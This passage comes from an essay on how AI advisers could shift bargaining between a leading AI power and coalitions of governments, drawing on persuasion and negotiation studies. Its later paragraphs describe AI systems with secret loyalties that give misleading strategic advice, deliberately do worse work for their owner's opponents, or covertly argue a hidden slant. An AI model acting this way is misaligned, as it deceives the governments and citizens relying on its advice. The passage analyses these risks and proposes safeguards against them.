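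Coalition members would have to be willing to share the offers they receive, though, and a member with a good offer has a reason to keep it secret. The American committee that controls the strongest AI in *AI 2027* deals with a similar problem by letting every member see the records of all conversations with it, so that no member can secretly use the AI to plot against the others. A coalition could adopt the same rule for AI systems it controls, but not for an AI that a member runs in private.

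Checking claims may be just as useful. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims, with a correlation of 0.05. They were judging a fast stream of claims on their own, whereas a government could have another AI check each one before replying.

Members could also use AI to model the leader. The bystander in Che and colleagues' model may stay out because she cannot tell whether she is next. If she could use AI to work out that the leader meant to attack her, the leader could no longer rely on her uncertainty. But if she learned that she was safe, she would have a good reason to stay out, so better information about the leader's aims would strengthen some coalitions and weaken others.

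A coalition member that used an AI agent to negotiate might leave the coalition for less than it could have got if the agent gave in too easily. In *Cooperate to Compete*, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted first offers much more readily than people did.

How much a better AI would help the leader is harder to estimate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that some were more persuasive than others, even though all came from major American companies. This suggests that access to the best model matters, but the participants had no opposing AI to advise them. When two AI-advised governments negotiate, the weaker adviser may only need to recognise a bad offer, which is easier than designing a clever one.

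The gap may also stay small. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the assumption in *AI 2027* that one American company dominates. It gives the leading company two rivals only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A rival could then give a coalition member advice nearly as good as the leader's. A month could still matter a great deal if AI had made progress much faster by then.

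### When the members depend on the leader's AI

If the members use AI that the leader supplies, the leader might be able to influence the advice they get. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a version of this on 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, this shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly shifted it by 21 points.

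Secret persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, the slanted chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of its users. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden slant, the effect was about five times as large. An official who asked an AI adviser about the coalition every day would give it far more opportunities than these voters did. The results are therefore more reassuring about ordinary users than about governments that use the leader's AI to decide how to deal with the leader.

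Forethought warns that an AI with a secret loyalty could give its owner's opponents misleading strategic advice and deliberately do worse work for them. In the fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI supplies the AI advisers of the council that oversees American AI. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails without Apex having to pay anyone. Citizens who consult their own AI advisers also hear that the merger is good for the country, because most of those advisers come from the two companies that want to merge.

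The leader could also learn the members' interests directly, by reading their conversations with an AI. A government that asks an AI how much it could concede has told the AI its reservation price. A leader who can read that conversation no longer has to infer the price from speeches or worry much about bluffing. In Cason and Mui's experiment, leaders who could read the members' messages used them to choose a victim. Access to the conversations would remove several of the obstacles described above, but it would not make the leader's promises credible or change the minds of members who refuse any offer.

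To limit such risks, Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, and that AI companies check their models for secret loyalties and share their capabilities more widely. The checks might fail if the leader's AI is far better than the inspectors'. Independent suppliers' AI could also give worse advice. The leader could exploit this gap by offering its best system to some members and withholding it from others, much as the United States has done with chips. Members that accepted would be better equipped than their allies, except in dealing with the leader.
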